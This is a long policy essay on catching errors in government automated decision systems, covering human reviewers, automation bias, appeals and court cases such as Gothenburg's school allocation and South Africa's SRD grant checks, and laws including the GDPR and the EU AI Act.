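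The agency should count errors separately for each group. In the opening example, the program makes 10,000 errors and caseworkers make 50,000, so an agency that looked only at the totals might use the program for every case. Counting by group would show a third option, which is to let the program decide the 990,000 cases it gets right and send the other 10,000 to caseworkers, who would get about 500 wrong. This only works if the agency can identify the group in advance, but people with two employers are not hard to find in payroll records.

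The agency should also record how bad each error is. Suppose each caseworker error costs a claimant £20 on average, and each program error costs £300. The caseworkers' 50,000 errors would then cost claimants £1 million, and the program's 10,000 would cost them £3 million. These totals don't show how much the loss harms each person. A debt of A$4,000 is a nuisance to someone who now has a good job but may be ruinous to someone still on benefits, and an accusation of fraud can do more damage than the debt itself. The agency would have to decide how to weigh such harms, and people who agree about every error might still disagree about which system is better.

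Few agencies seem to have run such a test, although the Australian government could have done so cheaply. Its compliance officers had been reviewing about 20,000 files a year, and for many of these they had obtained the dates on which people earned their wages. Before sending any letters, the department could have run the averaging program on those files and compared the resulting debts with the ones its staff had calculated. The test would probably have made the program look more accurate than it was, since staff had picked the files most likely to contain a real overpayment. But it would also have checked averaging against thousands of debts that officers had calculated from actual pay records, and averaging could not have reproduced those debts for anyone with earnings like Amato's.

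## Whether a human reviewer catches the system's mistakes

Agencies seldom test a program against their staff in this way, but many have an official check individual decisions before or after they take effect. This case review seems an obvious safeguard, since a reviewer might notice that a claimant has two employers, or that she earned all of last year's wages before she claimed.

Catching an automated system's mistakes is harder than it sounds. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called overseeing such a system "an impossible task". Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes the underlying problem as a mismatch between skills and responsibilities. An agency usually adopts software because it does something better than the staff, then asks the same staff to judge when it has gone wrong. Automation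 can also make the rest of the job harder while people's skills fade.

Suppose a program gets 50 of every 1,000 decisions wrong, and a reviewer catches 15 of the 50. She will also overturn some decisions that were right. If she overturns more than 15 of the 950 correct ones, or about 1.6%, the agency would make fewer mistakes without her. If a better program makes only 10 mistakes and she again catches 30% of them, the limit falls to 3 of the 990 correct decisions. A reviewer therefore finds it harder to improve on better software. These sums count every mistake equally, though, and a reviewer who prevents three wrongful refusals but causes five mistaken approvals may still be worth having.

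### What 41 policies ask of reviewers

Green examined 41 documents, including laws, bills, official guidance and papers about two controversial kinds of risk score. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, as the European Union's data protection law does. Fourteen require officials to keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

Green thinks none of these approaches works. A restriction on fully automated decisions may not apply once an official clicks "approve", however little thought she gives the decision. Many of these policies also let people request human review, but this helps only those who know they can ask, and the review often comes after the harm.

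Giving officials discretion doesn't help if they use it badly. Police in London who checked matches from a facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output when other evidence contradicts it. American judges often err the other way, following a system's advice selectively. They frequently override recommendations to release defendants, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

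None of the policies that ask for "meaningful" oversight defines the term. They generally call for reviewers who have the authority to overrule the software, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and others in which automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to check.

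Green also objects that a promise of human review makes a bad system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts re-arrest, when sentencing offenders, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that if a score cannot change any sentence, there is no reason to use it.

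Human review also gives managers someone to blame. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, their chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

The objection about legitimacy seems right, and would hold even if reviewers were fairly good at their job. Green's claim that people cannot do the job is harder to assess. A judge who detains someone whose score favors release may know something that the score leaves out, so not every override is a mistake, although this hardly explains the racial differences. Green also acknowledges one study in which reviewers overrode many of a program's errors.

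### When child welfare workers saw the wrong score

That study concerns a telephone hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a score from 1 to 20, which a program calculated from government records. The score estimated how likely it was that the authorities would remove a child from home or receive another report about the family. When the score for risk of removal was 18 or higher, the program labelled the investigation mandatory, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

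A technical fault caused the program to read some records as zero, so workers sometimes saw a score that was too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a study of 11,802 reports, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with what workers did. Researchers could not ethically have shown hotline workers false scores on purpose, so the fault gave them a rare chance to test whether workers catch the program's mistakes.

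The workers did well when the score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, but only about 30% of the rest. After investigating, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

They did less well when the score was too high. They investigated 66% of all reports labelled mandatory and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. The lower rate shows that they noticed something was wrong, but they still followed most of the false labels. A "mistake" here only means that correct data would have produced a different score, so some of those families may still have needed a visit for reasons that emerged in the call.

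De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well partly because they had heard the call and could open the full records, which showed the history that the program had treated as zero. They had also learned the job before the score existed. New staff who have always worked with the score might not do as well.

The workers apparently never discovered the fault itself. They corrected one family's case at a time while the same fault kept producing wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have spotted it if the screen had shown the figures behind each score, though they might also have trusted those figures and stopped opening the records.

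### A bail court with and without a score

The Allegheny study looked back at unplanned events, whereas *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a randomised trial of 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. In about half of the cases, chosen at random, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a defendant's age and criminal history to estimate the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime. A formula converts these estimates into a recommendation to release the defendant on a signature or require cash bail.

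Seeing the recommendation influenced judges' decisions. When the recommendation was cash bail, judges required bail in 43% of cases when they did not see the recommendation and 52% when they did. Judges' overall agreement with the recommendations rose from 69.9% to 75.5% when they saw them.

It is harder to tell whether the judges' decisions improved, because some outcomes are missing, as in the New York bail study. Randomisation avoids part of this problem. In an invented example, judges see no scores for one group of 1,000 defendants but do for another.

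| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released on a signature | 750 | 740 |
| Of these, missed court | 150 | 145 |
| Required to post bail | 250 | 260 |

Random selection makes the groups alike, so about the same number in each would have missed court if judges had released everyone on a signature. Judges with the score required bail from 10 more people than judges without it. Of those 10, 5 would have missed court and 5 would have turned up, so judges with the score made 5 fewer mistaken releases but 5 more mistaken demands for bail, and the total number of mistakes was the same.

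The real trial had similar results. The recommendations made no significant difference to the judges' error rate, and judges did not reliably override the right ones. Following the formula automatically would have been worse, mainly because it would have required bail from more people who would have behaved without it. Replacing the judge with a large language model also produced worse decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues stress that these are interim data, which they use to illustrate their method.

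*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of preliminary data from the trial, also found little overall effect, but it found hints that the score made decisions more lenient for women regardless of their risk and stricter for men rated as risky. If this pattern is real, it is another case of people following advice selectively.

These results do not necessarily contradict the New York bail simulation, in which an algorithm did better than judges, because the Wisconsin formula uses only a few facts about each defendant and the courts and judges were different. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, concludes that the scores have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions so far. If judges mostly go on deciding as before, the scores cannot do much good or harm.

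### When people and software decide together

Outside the courts, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments comparing people alone, software alone and the two together. People with software did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the software alone, whichever was better. In almost all the experiments, a person saw the software's output and then made the final decision, much as a reviewer does.

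The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people were better than the software, the combination beat both. Where the software was better, adding a person made the results worse than the software's own. Two tasks from one of the experiments show the difference:

| Share of correct answers | People alone | Software alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
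| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment. If so, Bainbridge's problem is serious for government, because agencies tend to buy software for tasks their staff are not good at, as the people judging hotel reviews were not.

The pattern is the same for generative AI, software that produces text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People again did better with the software than without it, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also measured the software alone, people using the software did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. AI agents found the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers made only small checks, so the exact numbers are somewhat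 uncertain.

These averages can mislead an agency worried about shared errors. A caseworker who is worse than the program overall may still be far better with a group it always gets wrong, such as people with two employers. The 2026 analysis lends some support to giving her those cases, because combinations of people and software did better when each handled different parts of a task. However, the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

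### What a reviewer needs

The Allegheny workers had evidence from outside the program and enough authority to act on it. They declined a third of the investigations labelled mandatory, even though doing so required a supervisor's approval. Reviewers who see only the program's output and an "approve" button have much less of both.

Reviewers also need to find out whether they were right. If a hotline worker declines to investigate, she may hear of the family again only if somebody makes another report. Without feedback she can't tell her good overrides from her bad ones, and the software may gradually make her less alert. In the opinion piece *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) says his research linked tools that give direct answers to growing reliance on them. When such a tool later gave wrong guidance, people had become worse at spotting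 even obvious errors. One possible remedy, which Green thinks promising, is to have the reviewer record a preliminary decision before she sees the software's.

Of the things reviewers need to catch mistakes, time is the easiest to assess. Suppose a program decides 400 claims a day and gets 20 wrong. Five reviewers who each have six hours a day for checking can spend four and a half minutes on each claim. A proper check takes 20 minutes, because the reviewer has to read the file, compare it with payslips and perhaps telephone the claimant. Checking every claim properly would need 23 reviewers.

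With five reviewers, the agency can have them glance at all 400 claims or check 90 thoroughly. Suppose a glance catches 15% of errors and a thorough check catches 80%. Glancing at every claim would then catch 3 of the 20 errors. A random 90 claims would contain four or five errors, and thorough checks would catch about 3.6 of them. Thorough checks would therefore catch slightly more errors, but more than three-quarters of the claims would go unreviewed, and the agency could not truthfully say that "a human reviews every decision". At least 16 errors a day would get through either way.

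### Measuring what reviewers catch

The 15% and 80% are guesses, but an agency can measure the real figures by planting errors. It adds invented claims with known mistakes to the reviewers' ordinary work, without telling them which claims these are, and removes them before any payment or letter goes out. If reviewers catch 30 of 100 planted errors, their detection rate is about 30%. (With a sample of this size, the true rate is probably between 21% and 39%.)

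The agency can then estimate how many real errors it is missing. If the reviewers also caught 60 real errors that month, there were probably about 200 in the claims they checked, so about 140 got through. This assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones, which the agency has to judge. The agency can plant only the kinds of mistake it has thought of. Australian officials who saw nothing wrong with averaging a year's wages would not have planted a debt calculated that way as an error.

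The agency should plant correct decisions too, and count how many the reviewers overturn. The number of overrides alone is a poor test, although some of the guidance in Green's survey warns that a reviewer who agrees too often is not really deciding. Suppose 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions are wrong. A reviewer who overturns 100 at random would look independent because of her 10% override rate, but she would correct only about 5 errors and create about 95 new ones.

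Green wants agencies to collect evidence about reviewers before they adopt the software. He proposes replacing reliance on case review with two stages of institutional oversight, starting with a report in which the agency justifies using an algorithm at all. The agency would have to show that the use should not be banned outright, that the software is accurate and fair enough for the stakes, and that the decision does not depend too heavily on individual discretion. If the agency planned to have people oversee the software, it would first test how well people do this, using members of the public in a laboratory and then practitioners. It would keep monitoring its reviewers after the launch.

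In the second stage, the public or an elected body would have to approve the report before the agency could go ahead. Green bases this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

The proposal rightly requires an agency that says its staff will catch the system's mistakes to show that they can. But the people who approve a system may lack important information about it. The Australian Cabinet approved Robodebt on the basis of a proposal that did not mention averaging, and an elected council could be misled in the same way. A council might also approve a harsh system that it fully understands, because most voters will never have to deal with it.

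### When a language model writes the summary

The Allegheny workers could correct a wrong score because they had heard the call and could read the records. Officials may lose this advantage when a language model summarises the file for them. The summary could leave out Maya's message about her missed appointment and still contain only true sentences. An official with plenty of time and full authority to overrule the software would then have no reason to do so, because she would see no error in what she read.

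Invented facts are easier for a reviewer to catch than omissions. The software can link each statement to the passage it came from, and the reviewer can follow the link to check it. Links don't help with omissions because the missing information has no statement to link from.

*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to expect omissions in the difficult parts of a file. The researchers worked with a Canadian child welfare agency that feared its staff stayed involved with some families for too long. They had a language model pick out the case notes relevant to each family's goals, and compared its choices with their own. The model could help signal when a family was making progress or going off course, but it missed developments that took social work training to recognise, which were the ones practitioners most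 wanted help with. This is only indirect evidence about summaries, because the model was sorting notes rather than summarising them.

A summary should be judged against what officials read in practice. Caseworkers already struggle to find the important points in long files, and a tired official who skims 200 pages will miss some. An agency could compare the two using old files that each contain one decisive fact. It would give some reviewers the summary and others the full file, allow both groups the same amount of time, and count how many in each group reached the right decision.

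Once the tool is in use, reviewers could open the complete file for a random tenth of cases. If 300 of 10,000 summaries leave out something decisive, they would see about 30 of those. This would not help the other 270 people, but the agency could estimate how often the tool fails and perhaps learn what it tends to leave out. Asking a second model to check the first would be cheaper. Vaccaro and colleagues used one to check their own analysis, but they caution that models from different families may make similar errors.

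None of this is possible if the agency does not know a model wrote the text. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people involved with artificial intelligence in British public services, mostly about support for children with special educational needs and disabilities. Several said council staff were secretly putting confidential case notes into tools such as ChatGPT, despite national guidance against it. One spoke of "significantly over a thousand users a month". A manager who reads a colleague's account of a child's needs may therefore be reviewing a language model's work without realising it.

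### Checking every decision or only the refusals

An agency that cannot check everything has to choose what to check. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) proposes a rule for humanitarian aid under which software may queue people for human review but may not reject anyone by itself. The paper's model has not yet been trained on real decisions, so no results support the rule yet. The Canadian visa tool has a similar restriction, as it can approve applications but not refuse them.

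The rule would help the five reviewers a good deal. Suppose the program would approve 340 of the day's 400 claims and refuse 60, and that 12 of its 20 errors are among the refusals. It pays the 340 immediately. The reviewers check all 60 proposed refusals in 1,200 minutes and catch about 10 of the 12 errors. They still have time to check 30 approvals at random. They catch roughly three times as many errors as before, and nearly all of these would have left someone without money. Most mistaken approvals still go through, so the rule suits programmes in which a wrongful refusal does much more harm than an overpayment.

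Requiring a person to make each adverse decision is not enough. HMRC says its staff made all the mistaken child benefit suspensions. The rule also needs to specify what evidence a reviewer must look at before refusing or suspending anything.

People can also miss out on aid because of their place in a queue, without anyone deciding to refuse them. If there is money for 300 households and 1,000 apply, the household in 900th place will get nothing, whether or not an official reads its application. Togo's Novissi programme used mobile phone data to rank households for cash aid, and Nowak reports that in rural areas it ranked 53% of the households it was meant to reach too low to receive any. Choosing recipients by area, as the government had considered, would have missed between 55% and 67%, so the ranking was probably an improvement.

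An agency that uses software to rank applications for review should set a date after which an unread application counts as a refusal, so that the applicant gets reasons and can appeal. It should also have reviewers read some applications from the bottom of the list, where the software's worst mistakes would otherwise go unnoticed.

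## What appeals, courts, auditors and laws can correct

When an official misses a program's mistake, or no official looks, somebody outside the office has to find it. The claimant can appeal. A court, an auditor or an ombudsman (an independent official who investigates complaints about public bodies) may examine the system. Some governments also publish a register of the algorithms they use, often with an assessment of each one's likely effects. The details vary by country, but the five instruments usually work like this:

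| Instrument | What triggers it | What it can see | What it can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual appeal | A claimant disputes her own decision | Her file | A new decision for her |
| Judicial review | Someone sues, usually with a lawyer and before a deadline | The evidence that both sides bring to court | An end to an unlawful rule or practice |
| Ombudsman investigation | A complaint or, in many countries, the ombudsman's own concern | The agency's files and staff | Usually nothing, but it can recommend changes |
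| Audit | The auditor's own choice, often after press reports | The agency's records, data and spending | Usually nothing, but the agency normally has to respond |
| Register with impact assessment | A legal duty or the agency's own policy | Whatever the agency writes down | Nothing |

Bodies that can force changes to an automated system tend to see little of how it works, and those able to inspect it can usually only recommend changes. An error in allocating school places in Gothenburg, Sweden, went uncorrected for this reason.

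### School places across a river

In the spring of 2020, Gothenburg used a program to decide which public schools children would attend. According to an article for the policy foundation FEPS (2025), Swedish law required the city to base places on parents' choices and children's walking distances. The program used only the straight-line distance from home to school. A large river divides the city, and the program gave several hundred children places on the opposite bank, which meant long journeys.

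Charlotta Kronblad, who wrote the article, is a former lawyer who studies digital transformation at the University of Gothenburg. The program had placed one of her sons, and she sued the city. Her article is therefore one side's account, though she reports that the city's auditors later confirmed her main points.

An invented example shows how the program went wrong. Elsa lives on the south bank and Nils on the north, and each bank has a school with one place left.

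| | North School, straight line | North School, on foot | South School, straight line | South School, on foot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsa (south bank) | 1.0 km | 6.0 km | 1.8 km | 2.0 km |
| Nils (north bank) | 1.2 km | 1.5 km | 1.5 km | 7.0 km |

A program that minimises the total straight-line distance sends both children across the river, because that total is 2.5 km (1.0 + 1.5), compared with 3.0 km if each child stays on their own side. The children then have to walk a total of 13 km instead of 3.5 km. Elsa's bad placement also takes the place Nils should have had. Kronblad describes the same effect in Gothenburg, where children placed far from home displaced others who lived near those schools.

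The schools administration told unhappy parents that they could appeal. Suppose Elsa's parents appeal and the appeal body agrees that she belongs at South School, where Nils already has the place. Unless the school can fit in another pupil, Elsa has to stay where she is or displace him. The children should swap, but the appeal body cannot order that in a case about Elsa's place alone. In a real city, the necessary swaps may involve many families, including some who never appeal, so the only complete remedy is to run the whole allocation again with the correct distances.

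Kronblad therefore asked an administrative court to rule on the program itself. She had requested the code from the city in about 20 emails but had no access to it, so she gave the court a list of actual placements and worked backwards to what the program must have done. The court put the burden of proof on her, wanted her to identify the unlawful parts of the code, and rejected her claim.

The court's approach has some merit. The person who alleges a fault normally has to prove it, and a city could not defend every program against every parent's suspicion. But Kronblad had more than a suspicion, and the city held all the remaining evidence. A fairer rule would require an agency to explain its program once a claimant has shown a pattern of results that the law would be unlikely to produce. The judges could have ordered the city to run the program on a few invented children, such as Elsa and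 Nils, without having to read any code themselves.

After media reports, the city's auditors examined the system and about a year later confirmed what Kronblad had worked out. By then most of the children had settled into the wrong schools, and about 700 of them had to finish junior high school there.

Court cases brought by individuals can help to correct a systematic error. Danielle Johnson's case over her own benefits helped to change universal credit, and Deanna Amato's helped to end Robodebt. Both women could challenge a method of calculation that the government did not deny using. Kronblad's conclusion that individual redress can never correct a systematic error is therefore a little too strong, though it is true of ordinary appeals like Elsa's.

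### Bank checks in South Africa

In South Africa, claimants persuaded a court to rule against a whole system, but the system has stayed in place while the government appeals. The Social Relief of Distress grant began in May 2020 as pandemic relief for working-age adults who could not support themselves. It now pays R370 a month, about US$23, to some 8.5 million people. Applicants' income cannot exceed R624 a month.

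From the start, software compared applicants with government records of taxpayers, students receiving aid and people with unemployment insurance. allAfrica's *20 Years of Sassa* reports that the unemployment insurance records accounted for 2.1 million of 3.3 million early rejections. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA), which runs the grant, later said that up to 85% of those 2.1 million rejections, or nearly 1.8 million, may have been wrong.

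In April 2022 the government added a monthly check of every applicant's bank account. The check measures how much money came in, not what it was for. Suppose Thandi, an applicant with no income, receives R700 from her sister to pass on to their mother. The program counts this as Thandi's income and refuses her grant for the month.

Thandi could appeal online, but the regulations barred any evidence she had not submitted with her application, and the application form did not let her upload any. The tribunal would see the same R700 with no explanation. She would also have to file a separate appeal for each month, according to Briefly News' *SASSA SRD Grant Declined?*, and wait 60 to 90 days for each result. If her sister sent money every month, SASSA would refuse her two or three more times before she got the result of her first appeal.

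*SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that, according to the claimants' barrister, Jason Brickhill, people lodge a million appeals a month and 99% fail. A tribunal that mostly repeats the original check will mostly agree with it, even if the check is faulty, so the high failure rate does not by itself show that SASSA's decisions are nearly always right.

Brickhill also told the court that the databases may wrongly exclude as many as 33% of applicants. A 2021 research report suggested a false rejection rate of 35%, because the unemployment data were more than a year or two old. That estimate predates the bank checks, so it cannot be used as the present error rate. No court has made a finding on the exact figure.

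### The High Court's ruling and the appeal

Two organisations, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, began the case in July 2023. They brought testimony from 79 people, according to Daily Maverick (2026). The Department of Social Development replied that bank verification was one of its "most effective and accurate" ways to establish an applicant's means.

In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria held that both the database checks and the bank checks were unconstitutional (*Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, Twala, 2025). The judge accepted that a grant on this scale needs safeguards against fraud and waste. But both sides agreed that the databases were unreliable, and he thought it absurd to make applicants responsible for keeping the government's records up to date. SASSA had called the bank check a blunt instrument in its own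 reports.

He defined income as money received regularly from work, business or investments, so the R700 from Thandi's sister would no longer count. He let applicants bring new evidence on appeal, which the government had already conceded was needed, and required SASSA to take applications at its offices as well as online. The government asked for about two years to fix the problems, but he gave it four months to produce plans for dealing with late payments and for raising the grant and the income limit.

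Twala also concluded that the government was using the checks to keep eligible people off the grant and save money. It had estimated that 18.3 million people had incomes below the limit, but budgeted for 10.5 million. allAfrica reports that the department had said it introduced the bank test to stay within that budget, and that only 5.2 million people then qualified. The National Treasury answered that the checks removed people who were not entitled to the grant, and that no other method gave such reliable proof of income.

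The claimants had an easier task than Kronblad. The regulations described the checks and the government defended them openly, so nobody had to reconstruct a secret program. Dozens of people could also say how the checks had affected them.

It is less clear that the judge chose the best remedy. The claimants had proposed a narrower one, under which SASSA would have reported within six months on how it could correct the bank checks, and disregarded their results until the court was satisfied. He instead struck down the provision for bank checks altogether. His own definition of income suggests how a better check might work. SASSA could look for a similar deposit from the same employer every month, and ask the applicant about any other deposits.

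In March 2025 the same judge gave the government permission to appeal, allAfrica reported. His orders have therefore not yet led to changes to the grant, according to Sowetan's *Why government is challenging ruling on ‘exclusionary’ SRD grant* (2026). The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment. Officials later told Parliament that they could not finalise a permanent replacement for the grant until the court ruled, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*.

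At the hearing, the government's lawyers argued that about 15 million people are on the system and that replacing the automated process with human staff would cause "administrative paralysis", according to allAfrica's *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (2026). Brickhill replied that the in-person option would apply only to new applicants, and that most people would still apply online. The judges pressed the government about people too poor to own a phone. Its lawyers pointed to new kiosks at SASSA offices, but Brickhill said only some offices had them.

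His reply works better for the application form than for the checks. SASSA cannot have officials ask 15 million people about their bank deposits every month, but it could use the online system to ask only those who are about to be refused because of the check.

The Treasury also said that the claimants' demands would cost at least R93 billion a year. allAfrica gives the upper end of its estimate as R139 billion, and Roberts gives it as R109 billion. These figures include a larger grant and a higher income limit, so they are a poor measure of what correcting mistakes would cost. Paying the current R370 to all 18.3 million people would cost about R81 billion a year, roughly R44 billion more than paying 8.5 million. That is a lot of money for South Africa, and a court should hesitate before ordering a government to spend it.

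Brickhill answered that a government that needs to limit the number of recipients should change the eligibility rules openly. This seems right whatever the country can afford. A lower income limit would at least exclude less poor applicants, whereas the bank check excludes Thandi because her sister trusted her with R700.

### What ombudsmen and auditors can find out

An agency normally has to open its files to auditors, so they do not have to work out how a program operates from its results, as Kronblad did. That is how Britain's National Audit Office could establish that HMRC had moved the employment check on purpose. Auditors can also look for a problem before anyone complains, but they have many other things to examine, and Gothenburg's auditors acted only after the press did.

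An ombudsman's office receives complaints from many people, so its staff can compare them and notice a common cause that tribunal members hearing separate cases would miss.

But ombudsmen depend on what officials tell them. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated Robodebt within months of its launch. In its April 2017 report, the office recommended clearer letters and more help for recipients but did not say that averaging was unlawful. The government cited the report in defence of the scheme, which ran for another two and a half years. The Royal Commission later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office. In 2025 the office was much blunter about software that cancelled jobseekers' payments.

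### Legal rights against automated decisions

Legislation can make faults easier to find by giving people a right to an explanation or a human decision. The best-known example is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The article makes exceptions for contracts and explicit consent, but the most important exception for public agencies allows a national law to authorise such decisions if it includes suitable safeguards.

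Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have strengthened these rights. The first, in 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, which argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it. Article 22 may therefore still apply to an agency whose caseworkers nearly always follow a fraud score, even if they have to click "approve".

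The second ruling, in 2025, involved Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit-scoring company. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had actually used her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. The company could meet this requirement by telling her how different data would have changed the result. If it claims that the details are trade secrets, it must give them to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see.

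This ruling might have helped Kronblad in 2020. The fault would have been plain if the city had told her that a home 500 metres closer in a straight line would have changed her son's placement, however long his walk. Such an explanation would still have helped her challenge only her own case. But the GDPR also lets regulators order an organisation to change or stop its processing of personal data, so one complaint can lead to a correction for everyone.

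The EU's AI Act puts duties on agencies before anyone complains. It classes artificial intelligence systems used to decide who is eligible for essential public benefits, or to assign pupils to schools, as high-risk. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and agencies must assign that oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority. Public agencies must also assess a system's likely effects on people's fundamental rights before they first use it. Someone affected by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's part in it. The EU has postponed the start of the high-risk duties for these uses from August 2026 to December 2027.

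The Act may not cover some of the programs that have done the most harm. It defines artificial intelligence as a system that infers how to produce its output, and its preamble says this excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Robodebt and Colorado's benefits system would therefore probably fall outside the Act. Gothenburg's program is a harder case because it searched for the best of many possible allocations, which is more than applying a fixed rule. The GDPR applies to automated processing of personal data by any method, so it does not have this gap.

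Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows more automation by replacing the British version of Article 22 with a general permission for automated decisions, with stricter conditions for those that use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. A decision counts as fully automated if no person had any "meaningful" involvement in it. Green found that other policies used the same word without defining it.

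New Zealand is considering a broad permission to automate decisions specifically in welfare. The Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill came up for its first reading at the end of May 2026. According to the Green Party (2026), which opposes it, the bill would allow automation of any decision on benefits. The party argues that a computer cannot judge what a family needs to put food on the table this week or whether the rules fit its situation. This objection is strong for emergency payments, which depend on that judgement, but much weaker for an annual increase in everyone's pension, and a law could treat the two differently.

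Australia's government accepted the Royal Commission's recommendation for a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, and opened a consultation on one in November 2024. From December 2026, a separate change to privacy law will require organisations, including federal agencies, to disclose certain uses of automated decisions in their privacy policies. A benefit recipient could learn from such a policy that a program was involved, but probably not that it had averaged her wages.

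Neither these laws nor the South African ruling makes automation unlawful in general. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley makes this point in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), but adds that agencies must monitor their systems to make sure they meet constitutional requirements.

### What a public register reveals

A register could help with that monitoring if it contained the right information. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) tested one in a Dutch city on Avola, a program that applies the written rules on welfare benefits and advises caseworkers, who make the final decision. The researchers interviewed municipal staff and asked some of them, along with ombudsman staff and campaigners, to draw a map of how the city controls the program. They then looked for ways those controls might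 fail.

The register listed the data Avola uses, the laws it applies and how to complain. It also listed two impact assessments the city had carried out, one on data protection and one on fundamental rights, but did not include either assessment or list who had taken part. Campaigners could not tell when the assessments were done or whether they still applied to the current version of the software.

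City staff let the researchers read the fundamental rights assessment. It contained no evidence of rights violations, but it showed that the city did not track Avola's errors. The answer to a question about how the city measured errors was that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. The assessment also mentioned "legal tests" before launch without describing them. An ombudsman could not have used this document to check whether Avola applied the law correctly.

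The register also stressed that a caseworker has the final say. One campaigner pointed out that the register could not show the conditions under which caseworkers decide, such as how little time they have or whether they must justify disagreeing with the program. A member of the ombudsman's staff said it gave only "the illusion of explanatory power".

The study had only eight participants and covered one program in one city, and the failures it describes are mostly scenarios rather than events. Other evidence supports its findings, though. The researchers cite Rotterdam's Court of Auditors, which could not tell whom that city's register was meant to inform. They also cite research suggesting that registers have a "disciplinary effect", because an agency that has to list its algorithms must first find out which ones it has and consider the risks. A register may therefore help the agency more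 than it helps people outside it.

Publishing error rates would make registers much more useful to outsiders. *How to account for automated decision systems in the public domain?* points out that deciding which error rate is acceptable involves a value judgement, and argues that agencies should make their error analysis open and understandable. An agency that describes its errors as marginal has made that judgement for everyone else. If a city published that Avola wrongly refuses 1% of applicants overall but 8% of those with irregular earnings, its council could decide whether to accept those rates.

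### What delay costs

Most of these instruments are slow. The table shows the number of months from an early public challenge to the event that changed the system or ruled it unlawful.

| System | Early public challenge | Change or ruling | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's Medicaid rule | Newspaper report, May 2005 | Programmers corrected the rule, March 2007 | 22 |
| Universal credit and double wages | Court claim, April 2018 | Court of Appeal ruling, June 2020 | 26 |
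| Robodebt | Press reports, December 2016 | Government ended averaging, November 2019 | 35 |
| South Africa's bank checks | Court claim, July 2023 | No final ruling at the August 2026 hearing | More than 37 |

These cases probably took longer than average to resolve, since they became well known partly because they went on for so long. An error that an agency corrects in a week seldom appears in a law report.

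To compare the cost of delay with the cost of a remedy, suppose a program underpays 1,000 people by £100 a month each and would continue for five years if nobody intervened. An audit costs £150,000 and leads to a correction after 12 months, while a court case costs £300,000 and leads to one after 26 months.

| | Cost | Losses before correction | Losses prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | £150,000 | £1.2 million | £4.8 million |
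| Court case | £300,000 | £2.6 million | £3.4 million |

Both are well worth the money, and the difference between them comes mostly from the 14 extra months, not the lawyers' fees. If 50 of the 1,000 people appealed instead, at £200 each, and won immediately, their appeals would cost only £10,000 but prevent at most £300,000 of losses. The audit looks best here because the agency followed its recommendation. If the agency had ignored it, as it was usually free to do, the audit would have prevented no losses.

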